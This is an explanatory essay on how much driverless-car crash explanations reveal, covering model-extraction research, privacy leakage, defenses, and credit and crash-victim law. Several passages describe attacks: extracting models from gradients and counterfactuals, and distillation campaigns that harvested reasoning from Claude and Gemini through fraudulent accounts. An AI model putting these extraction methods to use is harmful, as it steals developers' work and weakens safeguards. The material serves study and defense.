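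## How much of the design does an explanation give away?

A company that explains an outcome reveals some of its system's design. How much it reveals depends on how exact the explanation is and how many explanations a rival can collect. For the simplest kind of system, one exact explanation can reveal the whole design.

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose the invented pole classifier worked this way, with the secret formula

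score = 3 × width + 2 × contrast + lidar points − 60.

A pole 20 cm wide, with 30 percent contrast and 30 lidar points, scores 90, which is below the 100 needed to count as an obstacle, so the car ignores it. To report exactly how each input influenced the score, the company has to state the weights, which are 3 points per centimeter of width, 2 per percentage point of contrast, and 1 per lidar point. A rival who also knows the pole's measurements and score can then work out that the formula subtracts 60.

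A common type of explanation reports the gradient, meaning how much the output changes with a small change in each input. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) points out that in any linear model, the gradient equals the weights whatever the input values are, so a single explanation reveals them.

A verbal list of factors gives away far less than the exact influences do. If a rival knows only that each of three weights is between 0.01 and 10.00, to two decimal places, there are a billion possible combinations. The exact influences would leave only one, but a list that ranks the inputs by weight, without numbers, leaves about 166 million.

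Counterfactual explanations fall in between. This pole would have counted as an obstacle with a width of 23.3 cm, a contrast of 35 percent, or 40 lidar points. Any one of these facts reveals little, but together they reveal how the system would classify every possible object, because the weights are inversely proportional to the necessary changes of 3.33, 5 and 10 and so are in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1.

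How much a counterfactual reveals also depends on how the company measures which one is "nearest". Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that one exact counterfactual reveals a whole linear classifier if the company uses straight-line distance, because the nearest passing input then changes every factor in proportion to its weight. If the company instead adds up the absolute changes, as Wachter and colleagues suggested, a rival may need one more counterfactual than there are factors. But Wachter and colleagues also recommended giving people several different counterfactuals, which removes some of that protection.

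This is a practical problem for lenders. Otto and colleagues note that banking rules favor simple models that people can interpret. Their results also cover logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

### Copying more complicated models

Researchers have copied more complicated models too. In model extraction, an attacker sends a system many queries and uses its answers to build a working copy. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs copied small neural networks that predicted income, reoffending and credit default (*Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, 2020). Khouna, Ferry and Vidal copied decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple tests, and random forests, which combine many trees (*From Counterfactuals to Trees*, 2025). Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, including one on a larger image network (*SoK*,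 2026).

In the table, accuracy is how often the copy is right, and agreement is how often it matches the original.

| Model copied | Explanation | Queries | Quality of the copy | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small network for handwritten digits | Gradient | 10 (1,000 with labels alone) | 95% accuracy | Milli and colleagues |
| Small networks for income, reoffending and credit | Counterfactual | 250 | 90 to 98% agreement | Aïvodji and colleagues |
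| The same networks | Counterfactual | 1,000 | 92 to 99% agreement | Aïvodji and colleagues |
| Decision trees and random forests | Nearest counterfactual | Depends on the model's size | 100% agreement | Khouna and colleagues |
| Larger image network, copied without real images | Gradient | 2.5 million (20 million without gradients) | 81% accuracy | Oksuz and colleagues |

Each result depends on what the attacker knows and can ask for. Khouna and colleagues assume the attacker chooses every query and can demand the nearest counterfactual within any chosen range of inputs. Aïvodji and colleagues got only about 85 percent agreement on the income data when the attacker did not know what typical records looked like. Gradients also help the attacker less with larger models. They cut the number of queries Milli and colleagues needed by a factor of about 100 for small image networks, but only about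 10 for two larger ones.

None of this shows that a plain list of main factors is dangerous. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested that separately, using 30 combinations of datasets and model types. It compared two versions of the attack, one that varied the inputs that explanations ranked as most influential and one that varied inputs at random. On average, the ranking made no measurable difference.

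LIME also returns the cut-off values it uses to divide an input into ranges, and these improved agreement by up to 41 percentage points. But by default they are quartiles of the background data, so an attacker with similar data could reproduce most of the benefit. Magara and colleagues then built an attack that used no explanations, and on datasets with continuous inputs it beat the explanation-based attack by 7 points.

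The models were fairly simple, and the attacker knew the type of model, saw its probabilities and could send 100 to 1,000 queries. Under those conditions, the predictions alone revealed most of what the attacker needed, so withholding the explanations would have protected very little. Oksuz and colleagues recommend always comparing an attack that uses explanations with the same attack without them, which many studies don't do.

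Companies that sell access to language models face copying on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It says one of them, DeepSeek, asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. Anthropic competes with these companies, but Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports similar attempts, including a campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning, which users normally see only in summary.

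Summaries may not be enough protection against an attacker who can make many queries. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) trained a model to reconstruct detailed reasoning from questions, answers and, optionally, summaries. Other models learned more from the reconstructions than from the answers and summaries.

### Why a crash report is different

All of these attackers could send many inputs and knew exactly what they had sent. A rival that reads a recall filing gets an account of one or a few events it did not choose, usually without the sensor recording. It also can't submit its own street scenes to Waymo's software and ask for explanations.

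An attacker who can choose the queries needs far fewer of them. Suppose a car ignores anything narrower than a secret width, somewhere between 0 and 100 cm. By choosing the width of each test object, the attacker can halve the range each time, so seven tests narrow it to less than 1 cm. If the widths come from random crashes instead, it takes about 255 crashes to do as well on average.

But random cases are not always safe. In their main test, Aïvodji and colleagues used random samples of realistic records as queries, which they could have sent all at once. A loan broker who saw 250 applications to the same lender, each with an exact counterfactual, might therefore build a decent copy of the lender's model. Otto and colleagues also show that new decisions can be worked out from a collection of past ones. For example, if a linear classifier ignores two poles, it must also ignore any pole whose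 measurements lie on a straight line between theirs.

A car company is safer than the lender mainly because its published crash reports contain only a few facts about a scene that the car recorded in millions of numbers. The broker, by contrast, has every input the lender's model used, perhaps 20 numbers per applicant.

An attacker could learn little about any one system's design from the thousands of crash reports that NHTSA expects each year, because the reports come from dozens of companies and many software versions, and most of them don't explain the crash. Even 500 full explanations of the same software, with ten exact numbers in each, would contain only 5,000 numbers, far too few to determine a network with millions of weights. A rough copy takes less information, but a rival with its own cars would probably learn more from its own driving data.

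Companies also have to guard against copying that doesn't rely on explanations. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists reverse engineering and unauthorized access among the ways to steal a vehicle's vision model.

### What a rival could learn from hundreds of reports

Over time, a rival could still collect a useful list of rules and mistakes from such explanations. The NTSB's account of the Tempe crash, for example, included Uber's object categories and braking limits.

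The categories are of little use to a rival, since any developer needs labels for vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians. The braking limits are more useful, because Uber presumably tested a fair amount before settling on 7 m/s². But an outsider can measure how hard a car brakes on a public road, at least in ordinary traffic. A threshold for an internal score is almost useless by itself. If Waymo disclosed the damage score above which its cars avoid an object, a rival would still need the software that computes the score.

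Comparing reports over time can reveal more than any single report. The NTSB published both the jerk limit Uber used before the crash and the one it used afterward, so competitors could see that Uber had decided to let its cars brake much more abruptly.

The mistakes described in Waymo's filings are probably what rivals would find most valuable. A rival can test its own cars on poles level with the road, pickups towed at an angle and flooded streets without first having similar crashes. Waymo loses some of its lead, but the public gets safer cars from its competitors. A regulator has good reason to want that, so this kind of leakage is a weak argument for secrecy.

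### Would people game the system?

Milli and colleagues mention another reason for secrecy: people who know how a model works may game it more easily, making its predictions less accurate.

Gaming is a concern when people control the inputs. An applicant who learns that $2,000 more in savings would have secured a loan could borrow the money from a relative for a week. But if the reason was missed payments, the obvious remedy is to start paying on time, which makes the applicant a better borrower. A lender can reduce gaming by relying on factors that are hard to fake. It should probably do this even if it gives no explanations, since applicants can also discover easy tricks by trial and error.

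With cars, sabotage is a bigger worry than cheating. Someone who knows that a car may fail to detect heavy smoke could use smoke to cause a crash. The company can reasonably withhold the details until it has repaired the flaw, when they become much less useful to a saboteur. If the repair fails, as Waymo's school bus update may have, the details remain useful.

A good copy of a model would be more dangerous, because an attacker could use it to search privately for inputs that also fool the original. But an attacker can't build one from a few crash reports.

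### Could explanations expose personal data?

An explanation can reveal facts about the person it concerns. Suppose a lender reports that income added 60 points to an applicant's score. Anyone who knows that the lender gives 3 points per $1,000 of income can work out that the applicant earns $20,000. Oksuz and colleagues describe a study of a similar attack using explanations from commercial services, including Google's and Microsoft's. The attacker first sent in its own data to learn how inputs relate to explanations, then reconstructed other people's data from their explanations.

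Explanations can also help an attacker learn whether someone's record was in the training data. On one home-loan dataset, an attack based on counterfactuals correctly identified about 5 percent of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others. In several tests on two other datasets, it did little better than guessing. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a copied model can in turn leak training data.

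The risk is smaller when the explanation goes only to the person it is about, who already knows their own income. The lender then has to store it securely and limit who else can see it. Differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise during training, protects the people in the training data but does not automatically protect the applicant who receives the explanation, and it does not stop anyone from copying the model.

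After a crash, most of the personal data is in the video and the account of what people did. The NTSB described the Tempe operator's phone use because it was part of the cause. A company can usually blur faces and remove names without weakening the explanation, and an account of why a car hit a pole may contain no personal data.

### Ways to limit what leaks

A company can disclose less by naming coarser factors. Waymo could say that its software underestimated the damage the pole would do, without mentioning a score. But a factor can be so coarse that it explains nothing, as when Waymo attributed collisions with chains and gates to either detection or response. A reader should still be able to tell what kind of change would have prevented the crash.

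Rounding hides exact thresholds, but the company has to round in the direction that keeps the explanation true. In the linear example, the pole needed to be at least 23.3 cm wide to count as an obstacle. Rounding down to 23 would make the explanation false, because a 23 cm pole scores only 99. Rounding up to 25 keeps it true and makes the threshold harder to locate.

Adding random noise is riskier, since an attacker who can ask repeatedly may be able to average it out. Small changes to the explanations may not help much either. In one test cited by Oksuz and colleagues, altering the explanations changed the copies' accuracy by less than one percentage point. Counterfactuals generated with differential privacy did better, and copying was little easier with them than without explanations.

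Some defenses protect the model by damaging the explanation. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters the most important sentences in a model's written reasoning so that other models learn less from it. That may suit a company selling access to a chatbot, but it would be a bad way to explain a crash, because those are the sentences an investigator most needs to trust.

A limit on queries works best when the company knows who is asking. Aïvodji and colleagues warn that a few hundred queries can be hard to distinguish from normal use, and that an attacker can split them among several accounts. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When a company explains only crashes, the number of crashes limits the number of explanations, and a rival can't easily cause more.

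The exception is an outside examiner who checks an explanation by requesting reruns under conditions it chooses. An attacker would want the same kind of queries, and a proper check may need dozens of them. The company could tell the examiner only whether the car crashed in each rerun and withhold the internal scores. If the examiner needs the scores too, the company can give it the exact values under a duty of confidentiality and give everyone else rounded ones.

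## When is an explanation of the outcome the right thing to ask for?

An explanation is worth demanding only if someone can use it. Before turning to AI, Doshi-Velez and colleagues ask when society expects one person to explain a decision to another. They find three conditions:

- The decision affected someone else. An investor who loses their own money owes nobody an account of their strategy, but one who loses a client's money may.
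- It would be useful to know whether the decision was a mistake, because someone could then get compensation or prevent a repeat. A casino has no use for a gambler's reasons for a winning bet at roulette.
- There is some reason to suspect a mistake. The inputs may look wrong, as when a surgeon refuses to operate because of the phase of the moon. The result may make no sense, as when a driverless car veers off an empty road. Or the decision-maker may have a motive to abuse their position, as company directors sometimes do.

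All three are matters of degree. Weaker evidence of a mistake is enough to justify asking for an explanation after a serious injury, and strong evidence can justify asking about a minor harm, such as the damage to the Phoenix utility pole.

Under US law, a person who sues generally needs an injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy, and must allege some wrongdoing before the defendant has to answer. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend that, for now, the law should require an explanation from an AI system wherever it would require one from a person. This would prevent decision-makers from using AI to "hide", without requiring manufacturers to build explanations into simple products such as toasters.

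The condition about suspecting a mistake is hard to apply when the company holds the evidence. After the Cruise crash in San Francisco, an outsider who knew only that a hit-and-run driver had thrown a woman in front of the Cruise car might have thought the crash was bad luck. The best reason to suspect the software was that the car had then dragged her, which Cruise left out of its first reports. A duty to explain suspicious events therefore needs a separate duty to report events whether or not they look suspicious.

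### Are the reasons real?

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue against laws that require AI decisions to be explainable. They object to post-hoc explanations, in which a second algorithm generates reasons for the first one's decision. They call such reasons "fool's gold" because these may not be the reasons that produced the decision.

A plausible but false explanation can be dangerous, as an example with two pilots flying one behind the other shows. The pilot in front slows down because of thick cloud but says it was because the gap between the planes had grown too large. Either would be a good reason, but the pilot behind now doesn't know to expect the front plane to slow down in thick cloud, so the planes may collide the next time they meet it.

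Babic and Cohen also think the law should demand more of algorithms than of people. Appeals courts accept a judge's stated reasons partly because people often don't know their own motives, and it makes no sense to require the impossible. That reason doesn't apply to a simple model, whose results can be traced to the exact factors that produced them. The human standard is therefore a better guide to when a company should explain than to how accurate the explanation should be.

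The objection, like the similar one from Bordt and colleagues, is much weaker against a replay of the original software than against LIME. Babic and Cohen count a reason as real if changing the input would change the decision, and a replay tests that. But a replay can't show a cyclist how the car will behave on a different street, which the second pilot needed to know.

Babic and Cohen would replace post-hoc explanation with a presumption in favor of interpretable models, such as short decision trees, unless there is evidence that an opaque model would be more suitable. They would accept a less accurate model for rationing donor organs or in criminal justice if people could see the reasons for its decisions. They don't propose a general requirement, partly because it could hold back innovation. A car company could probably overcome the presumption easily, since a less accurate model may injure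 more people, but a lender would find it harder.

Some papers ask for more than an explanation of the outcome. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that a list of influential inputs does not establish whether the reasoning meets any explicit standard, and that developers should build inspectable reasoning into the system from the start. The first claim is right, since knowing that Cruise's software registered the woman as being beside the car doesn't settle whether a careful developer would have let the car move. But someone has to make that judgment anyway, and the explanation provides the facts for it. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026) concludes that we should avoid AI that largely replaces human decision-making and leaves people to check its outputs, which would rule out driverless cars however safe they were.

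### Safety figures and compensation instead

*Explanation and The Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023) argues that the explanations people want are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead. *No right to an explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) argues that in most cases a right to an explanation would be superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people want from it.

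This approach is attractive for driverless cars. A fleet may drive if it injures far fewer people than human drivers do, and the company pays for any injuries the fleet causes, even if the company did nothing wrong. This rule is called strict liability. The injured person doesn't have to fight over software, the company keeps its secrets, and it has a financial reason to fix whatever causes the most harm. Insurance can spread the cost.

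Doshi-Velez and colleagues accept that explanation is only one way to hold AI systems to account. They compare it with two others.

| Tool | Where it works well | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statistical evidence | People can fully define a good outcome and can wait for some bad ones to happen | Cannot assign blame for a particular decision |
| Theoretical guarantee, such as the proofs behind encryption | People can state both the problem and the solution exactly | Rarely possible in real-world settings |
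| Explanation | Nobody can fully specify the goal in advance, and inputs may be wrong | Takes engineering effort and may restrict the design |

Driving has something of all three. A crash rate is easy to define, but good driving isn't, because it includes behaving properly around a fire or a stopped school bus. A guarantee could cover a narrow part of the software. Suppose Cruise had proved that its car would never drive on after the software recorded a frontal collision. Even a flawless proof would not have prevented the car from dragging the woman, because the software recorded a side impact.

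Statistics can sometimes make up for a missing explanation. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts evidence rules for US federal courts, has drafted a possible rule for AI output that a party presents at trial without an expert witness. Under the draft, if nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the court should usually find the result unreliable. But the party may still get it admitted, for example by having an expert explain how the developer trained the system and by citing validation studies that show a low error rate. In May 2026 the committee held the draft back for more study, and any version is more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

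A system's error rate is a sensible basis for deciding whether a jury should see its output. But a low error rate doesn't show whether a particular result is one of the errors. The rate is even less helpful after a crash, because something has already gone wrong and we need to find out what it was.

Averages can also hide a fault that would be easy to repair. Suppose human drivers would have caused 100 serious injuries over a certain distance, and a robotaxi fleet causes 10. The fleet should clearly stay on the road. But if one software fault causes four of the 10 injuries, leaving it in place would be hard to defend, and no one could tell from the total that the fault exists.

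Rare faults take a long time to show up in mileage data. If a fault causes one bad event every 5 million miles on average, there is still about a 5 percent chance of seeing no events in the 15 million miles after a repair that did nothing (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). A regulator relying on mileage alone would therefore need roughly 15 million miles without a repeat to be reasonably confident that the repair had helped at all.

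Strict liability has a different gap, since it applies only when someone is injured. Waymo's cars created a real danger when they drove past school buses that had their lights flashing, but there were no collisions. There was nobody to compensate, an insurer would have had no claims to pay, and the crash rate would not have changed. Strict liability also gives a company a reason to find the cause of a crash but no reason to tell its competitors, whose cars may have the same fault.

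Liability rules do not always remove an injured person's need for an explanation. Under US product liability law, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe it, someone injured by a poor design can recover damages without showing how the company came to choose it. But they may still have to show that the design was poor. If several parties could be responsible, someone must also decide how much each one pays. Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explainability matters* that whether a medical AI system can explain its results affects how liability is divided between the doctor or hospital and the manufacturer. A robotaxi has no driver to share liability, and the law could make the operator pay first and settle with its suppliers later.

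Karlan and Kugelberg concede that occasionally only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare to support a right to an explanation. Rarity is a weak objection to a duty to explain that begins only after a crash or a serious traffic violation.

The same reply works against a more technical argument. Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* bases such a right on informed self-advocacy, people's interest in understanding and responding to decisions that affect their lives. Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, answer that in open-ended settings, where nobody can set the criteria in advance, making explanations both reliable and checkable reduces accuracy. They conclude that self-advocacy can't support a general right, though legality, fairness or trust may justify requiring an explanation in some cases.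 Driving is probably open-ended in this sense, but explaining a crash afterwards avoids most of the loss of accuracy.

### When the code matters

The best case for going beyond an outcome-level explanation comes from criminal trials. Prosecutors increasingly rely on privately owned software, and its developers often refuse to show defendants how it works. Wexler, in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), describes a Pennsylvania death penalty case in which the defendant could not get the source code of the program that generated the critical evidence against him. She argues that trade secrets should have no special privilege in criminal cases. A court can instead issue a protective order, which restricts who may see the material and how they may use it.

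Michaels (2023) points out in *Elevating Corporate Profits over Individual Liberty* that courts in patent lawsuits often order a company to show its code to a direct competitor's side, for example on a standalone computer with someone watching. Criminal defendants get access less often, although they risk prison and could rarely build a rival product.

Several of these disputes concern TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a suspect. In 2015, a California appeals court overturned an order to disclose the program's code to a man accused of a 1977 murder. By 2021, eighteen courts had refused to allow an independent review. But that year a New Jersey appeals court held in *State v. Pickett* that a defendant who shows a particular need may examine the code, test records, bug reports and change logs under a protective order. The earlier courts had relied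 largely on validation studies and the testimony of TrueAllele's creator, Mark Perlin. Seven of the 36 studies had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin was an author of six of those.

Problems with two similar programs influenced the New Jersey court. New York City's medical examiner had used one of them, FST, in thousands of prosecutions. FST had passed several validation studies, but outsiders who read its code found that it sometimes dropped DNA locations from the calculation without notifying the user, and so overestimated the likelihood of guilt. The other program, STRmix, is weaker evidence for access to the code, because the court accepted that testing had revealed its errors before anyone read it.

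An explanation of the single result might have exposed the problem with FST if it had listed every DNA location used in the calculation, because an expert might have noticed the gaps. But nobody had a reason to look, since there is no independent way to check the true value of such a calculation and a wrong answer looks just like a right one. With a crash, everyone can see that the car hit something. Code is therefore more important in a criminal case, where the first task is to find out whether there was an error at all.

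Disclosing the design isn't always necessary, even to find out whether an error affected the outcome. Michaels cites Wexler's account of a New York prisoner who lost his chance of parole because of a flawed risk score. He found a mistake in the data behind the score but could not prove that it mattered, because the developer treated the weights as a trade secret. The developer could have shown whether it mattered without revealing the weights, by correcting the mistake and running the program again.

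It is consistent to want explanations in some cases and code in others. Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic argued for access to TrueAllele's code, according to its *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021). Mason Kortz belonged to that clinic, and he and Doshi-Velez led the group that argued for explanation without disclosure.

For cars, the better argument for wider access is that explanations of single events can miss a pattern. Babic and Cohen imagine a judge who gives every Black defendant a harsher sentence and cites a lack of remorse each time. Each sentence looks justified until someone notices that the judge never mentions remorse when sentencing white defendants. Suppose a company's cars hit five pedestrians in dark clothing, and the company truthfully blames rain in one case, a parked van in another and glare in a third. Every explanation could pass a replay test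 even if the software is bad at detecting dark clothing.

Tschider, in *Beyond the "Black Box"* (2021), argues that explanations rarely provide what is needed to judge safety, which depends on how a company chose its data, trained the system and designed everything around it. She proposes that companies deposit these details for outside review, alongside black-box testing, instead of trying to explain the algorithm. A reviewer could then check how many pedestrians in dark clothing were in the training data, and could also uncover organizational failures like those behind the Tempe crash.

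### What each approach offers after a crash

The Cruise crash shows how much the answer depends on who is asking.

| | Safety figures and strict liability | Outcome explanation | Access to the design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Injured woman | Compensation without a dispute about software | Why the car moved again after it had stopped | A way for her expert to check Cruise's account |
| Engineer preventing a repeat | A warning, if the fault is common enough | Two faults to repair: the wrong impact location and the mislabeled map | Other situations that could trigger the same faults |
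| Regulator considering a recall | Whether the fleet is dangerous overall | Whether other cars share the fault | Whether the repair is likely to work |

The woman's most urgent need is compensation, and under strict liability she could get it before anyone understood the software. She would still need evidence of which injuries came from the Cruise car and which from the Nissan that hit her first, but that would come mostly from doctors and video. Unlike a payment, an explanation would separate the first impact, which may have been unavoidable, from the dragging, which was a preventable failure.

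An engineer at Cruise already had the code, so disclosure would have added nothing. The engineer needed the investigation itself. An engineer at another company has no access to Cruise's code and little use for it. The published explanation is enough to prompt an obvious test of whether that company's own car can locate a person when most of her body is out of the sensors' view.

The regulator has the strongest need for an explanation. One dragging incident is far too little data for statistics, and waiting for more incidents would be indefensible. The explanation showed that the car had followed its programming, so other cars with the same software would likely do the same. This supported recalling the whole fleet. If the cause had been a single broken sensor, the explanation would have supported a much smaller recall.

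To judge the repair, the regulator needs more than an explanation of the outcome. It could start with tests it chooses and ask for training data, internal test results or code if the repaired cars fail them. It should also ask for more when the same behavior returns after a recall, as it apparently did with Waymo and the school buses, because the company's explanation did not lead to a working repair the first time.

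## What must a company explain to the person harmed and to a court?

People who have been refused credit have the clearest legal rights to an explanation. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in court papers as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. CK asked the agency for an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 15 entitles anyone significantly affected by a fully automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

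Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was insufficient. But Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had met its obligation, although the agency had sent CK nothing more. CK sued again, and the Vienna court referred questions to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice. Its judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), is the leading European ruling on what such an explanation must contain.

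Telling a person that factors had "equal weight" explains little about the decision. Suppose an agency gives each person up to 100 points each for age, address and sex, averages the three numbers, and rejects anyone below 50. An applicant with 70, 10 and 60 points averages about 47. Telling her that all three factors counted equally would be true, but she could not work out from this that her address was the problem. Telling her that she would have passed if she had lived in a district worth 20 points would be more useful.

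### The procedure "actually applied"

The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The word "actually" matters in her case because the agency has to explain how it arrived at its real assessment if that differed from the score it sent her. A company also can't refuse to explain a decision because its system is complicated.

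The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand. The Court said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. For credit scoring, it suggested that a judge could accept a statement of to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The Court did not say how many counterfactuals a company should give or how it should choose them, so a company could still pick the ones that suit it best, as Bordt and colleagues feared.

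An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to get much more: the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted her to get a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so CK could check the explanation. For a simple scoring system, these disclosures would reveal nearly the whole design.

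The Court neither ordered the agency to give CK all of this nor ruled it out. A formula can be good evidence even if it is a poor explanation. If a company believes the information it owes someone contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs both sides' interests and decides whether the person may see all, some or none of it.

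This arrangement gives the person an explanation they can use and lets an authority or court see the trade secrets, but it may not require anyone to check that the explanation matches them. The Vienna court had worried that a company could send false information if nobody could verify it, and had asked whether a judge should check it independently. The Court of Justice requires the authority or court to balance the competing interests, but does not explicitly require it to test the explanation against the formula. An authority that has both would be well placed to do so.

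The balancing has to happen case by case, so the Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The rule is still on the statute book, but Austrian authorities and courts may no longer apply it, according to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts that the balancing will further burden data protection authorities. Delay is already a problem, since CK's dispute over a €10 phone contract took more than five years to get from the Austrian ruling in CK's favor to the Court of Justice's judgment.

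### What US lenders have to tell rejected applicants

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. Regulation B, which implements the act, generally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

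The reasons can be very brief. According to the regulation's official commentary, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had not lived there long enough, and listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender therefore lists the main factors in the notice but doesn't have to say whether changing one would have changed the decision. It also doesn't have to include its formula.

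Under the commentary, a lender that uses a scoring system may choose the reasons in either of two ways. It can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. The two methods can produce different reasons, as these invented scores show.

| | Points for income | Points for payment history |
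| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected applicant | 35 | 20 |
| Average for people who only just passed | 40 | 30 |
| Average for all applicants | 60 | 32 |

The main reason for the denial depends on the comparison group. Compared with people who only just passed, the applicant lost 10 points on payment history and 5 on income, so the main reason is payment history. Compared with all applicants, the applicant lost 25 on income and 12 on payment history, so the main reason is income. The first comparison is more useful to someone who wants to qualify next time. A lender that listed both factors would avoid most of the problem.

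These methods assume that each factor has its own points. A lender with a more complicated model first has to divide the score among the inputs, and methods for doing this, such as SHAP, can give different results. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, advised that a lender may not use a model so complex that it can't give specific and accurate reasons. The bureau withdrew dozens of its guidance documents in 2025, but the act and a binding regulation still require lenders to give reasons.

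### Do these rights reach the victim of a crash?

The US rules apply only to credit. The GDPR is broader, and a pedestrian hit by a driverless car could plausibly argue that it entitles them to an explanation. No human was involved in the car's decision about where to drive, the decision affected the pedestrian, and the car's video of them may count as personal data.

A court would probably still be reluctant to accept this. In CK's case, the Court of Justice said the main purpose of the explanation is to let people use their rights under Article 22, which include challenging the decision and getting a human to intervene. Neither right is much use after a crash, because nobody can retake a decision to brake. The GDPR's examples of decisions covered by Article 22 are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruiting without human involvement. Driving software also usually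 treats a pedestrian as an object to avoid, without evaluating their personal characteristics.

Even if such a claim succeeded, many victims could not bring one. The GDPR does not protect the data of people who have died, so a family could not use it after a crash like the one in Tempe. The owner of a damaged utility pole could not use it either, since the car processed no data about them. An injured pedestrian may get more from the ordinary right to a copy of their personal data. If the company can identify them in the recording, they can ask for the video of themselves, with other people blurred, which would give them part of the event record but not an explanation.

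Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people the right to clear and meaningful explanations of the role an AI system played in a decision that significantly affected them, and of the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR's right, this one can apply when a human makes the final decision with the help of an AI system. But it covers only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring. It also excludes one group on that list, the safety components of critical infrastructure, including road traffic management.

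Driverless cars are not on the list. The act treats road vehicles as products covered by EU vehicle-approval law, which is listed in Section B of Annex I, and only a few of the act's provisions apply to them directly. When the European Commission writes new vehicle rules, it must take into account the act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as record-keeping. Those requirements do not include Article 86, so a crash victim has no right to an explanation under the act.

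Rejected loan applicants also probably can't rely on Article 86 before December 2027, because it depends on the Annex III list of high-risk uses. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed much of the act, partly because technical standards were late. It took effect on July 27, 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the rules for Annex III uses now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that the 2028 date applies to products in Section A of Annex I, which does not include cars.

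### Europe's new liability rules

A crash victim in Europe must therefore rely on liability law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. With a driverless car, the company holds most of the evidence about the defect.

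Under Article 9 of the directive, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The order must be limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in a way that is easy to understand.

The directive's preamble adds that evidence can include documents the defendant has to create by compiling or classifying what it already has. A court could presumably order a company to turn its logs into a timeline of labels and predicted paths, like the one the NTSB published after the Tempe crash. It is less clear whether a court could order new simulations, such as a replay with a road edge added to the map, because these would produce new evidence. The directive gives claimants material for an explanation, but they may need their own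 expert to write it.

A company can't withhold information just because it is a trade secret. The court has to take the secret into account and can protect it, for example by limiting how many people may read a document or attend a hearing, or by releasing a redacted version.

If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence it was required to, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must do the same in two other situations:

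- The product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement that was intended to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

Even when the evidence is available, technical complexity can make it excessively hard to prove the defect or its link to the damage. In that case, the claimant only has to show that these are likely, and the court must then presume them. According to the preamble, machine learning can cause such difficulty, and claimants don't have to explain an AI system's characteristics to show that the difficulty exists. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

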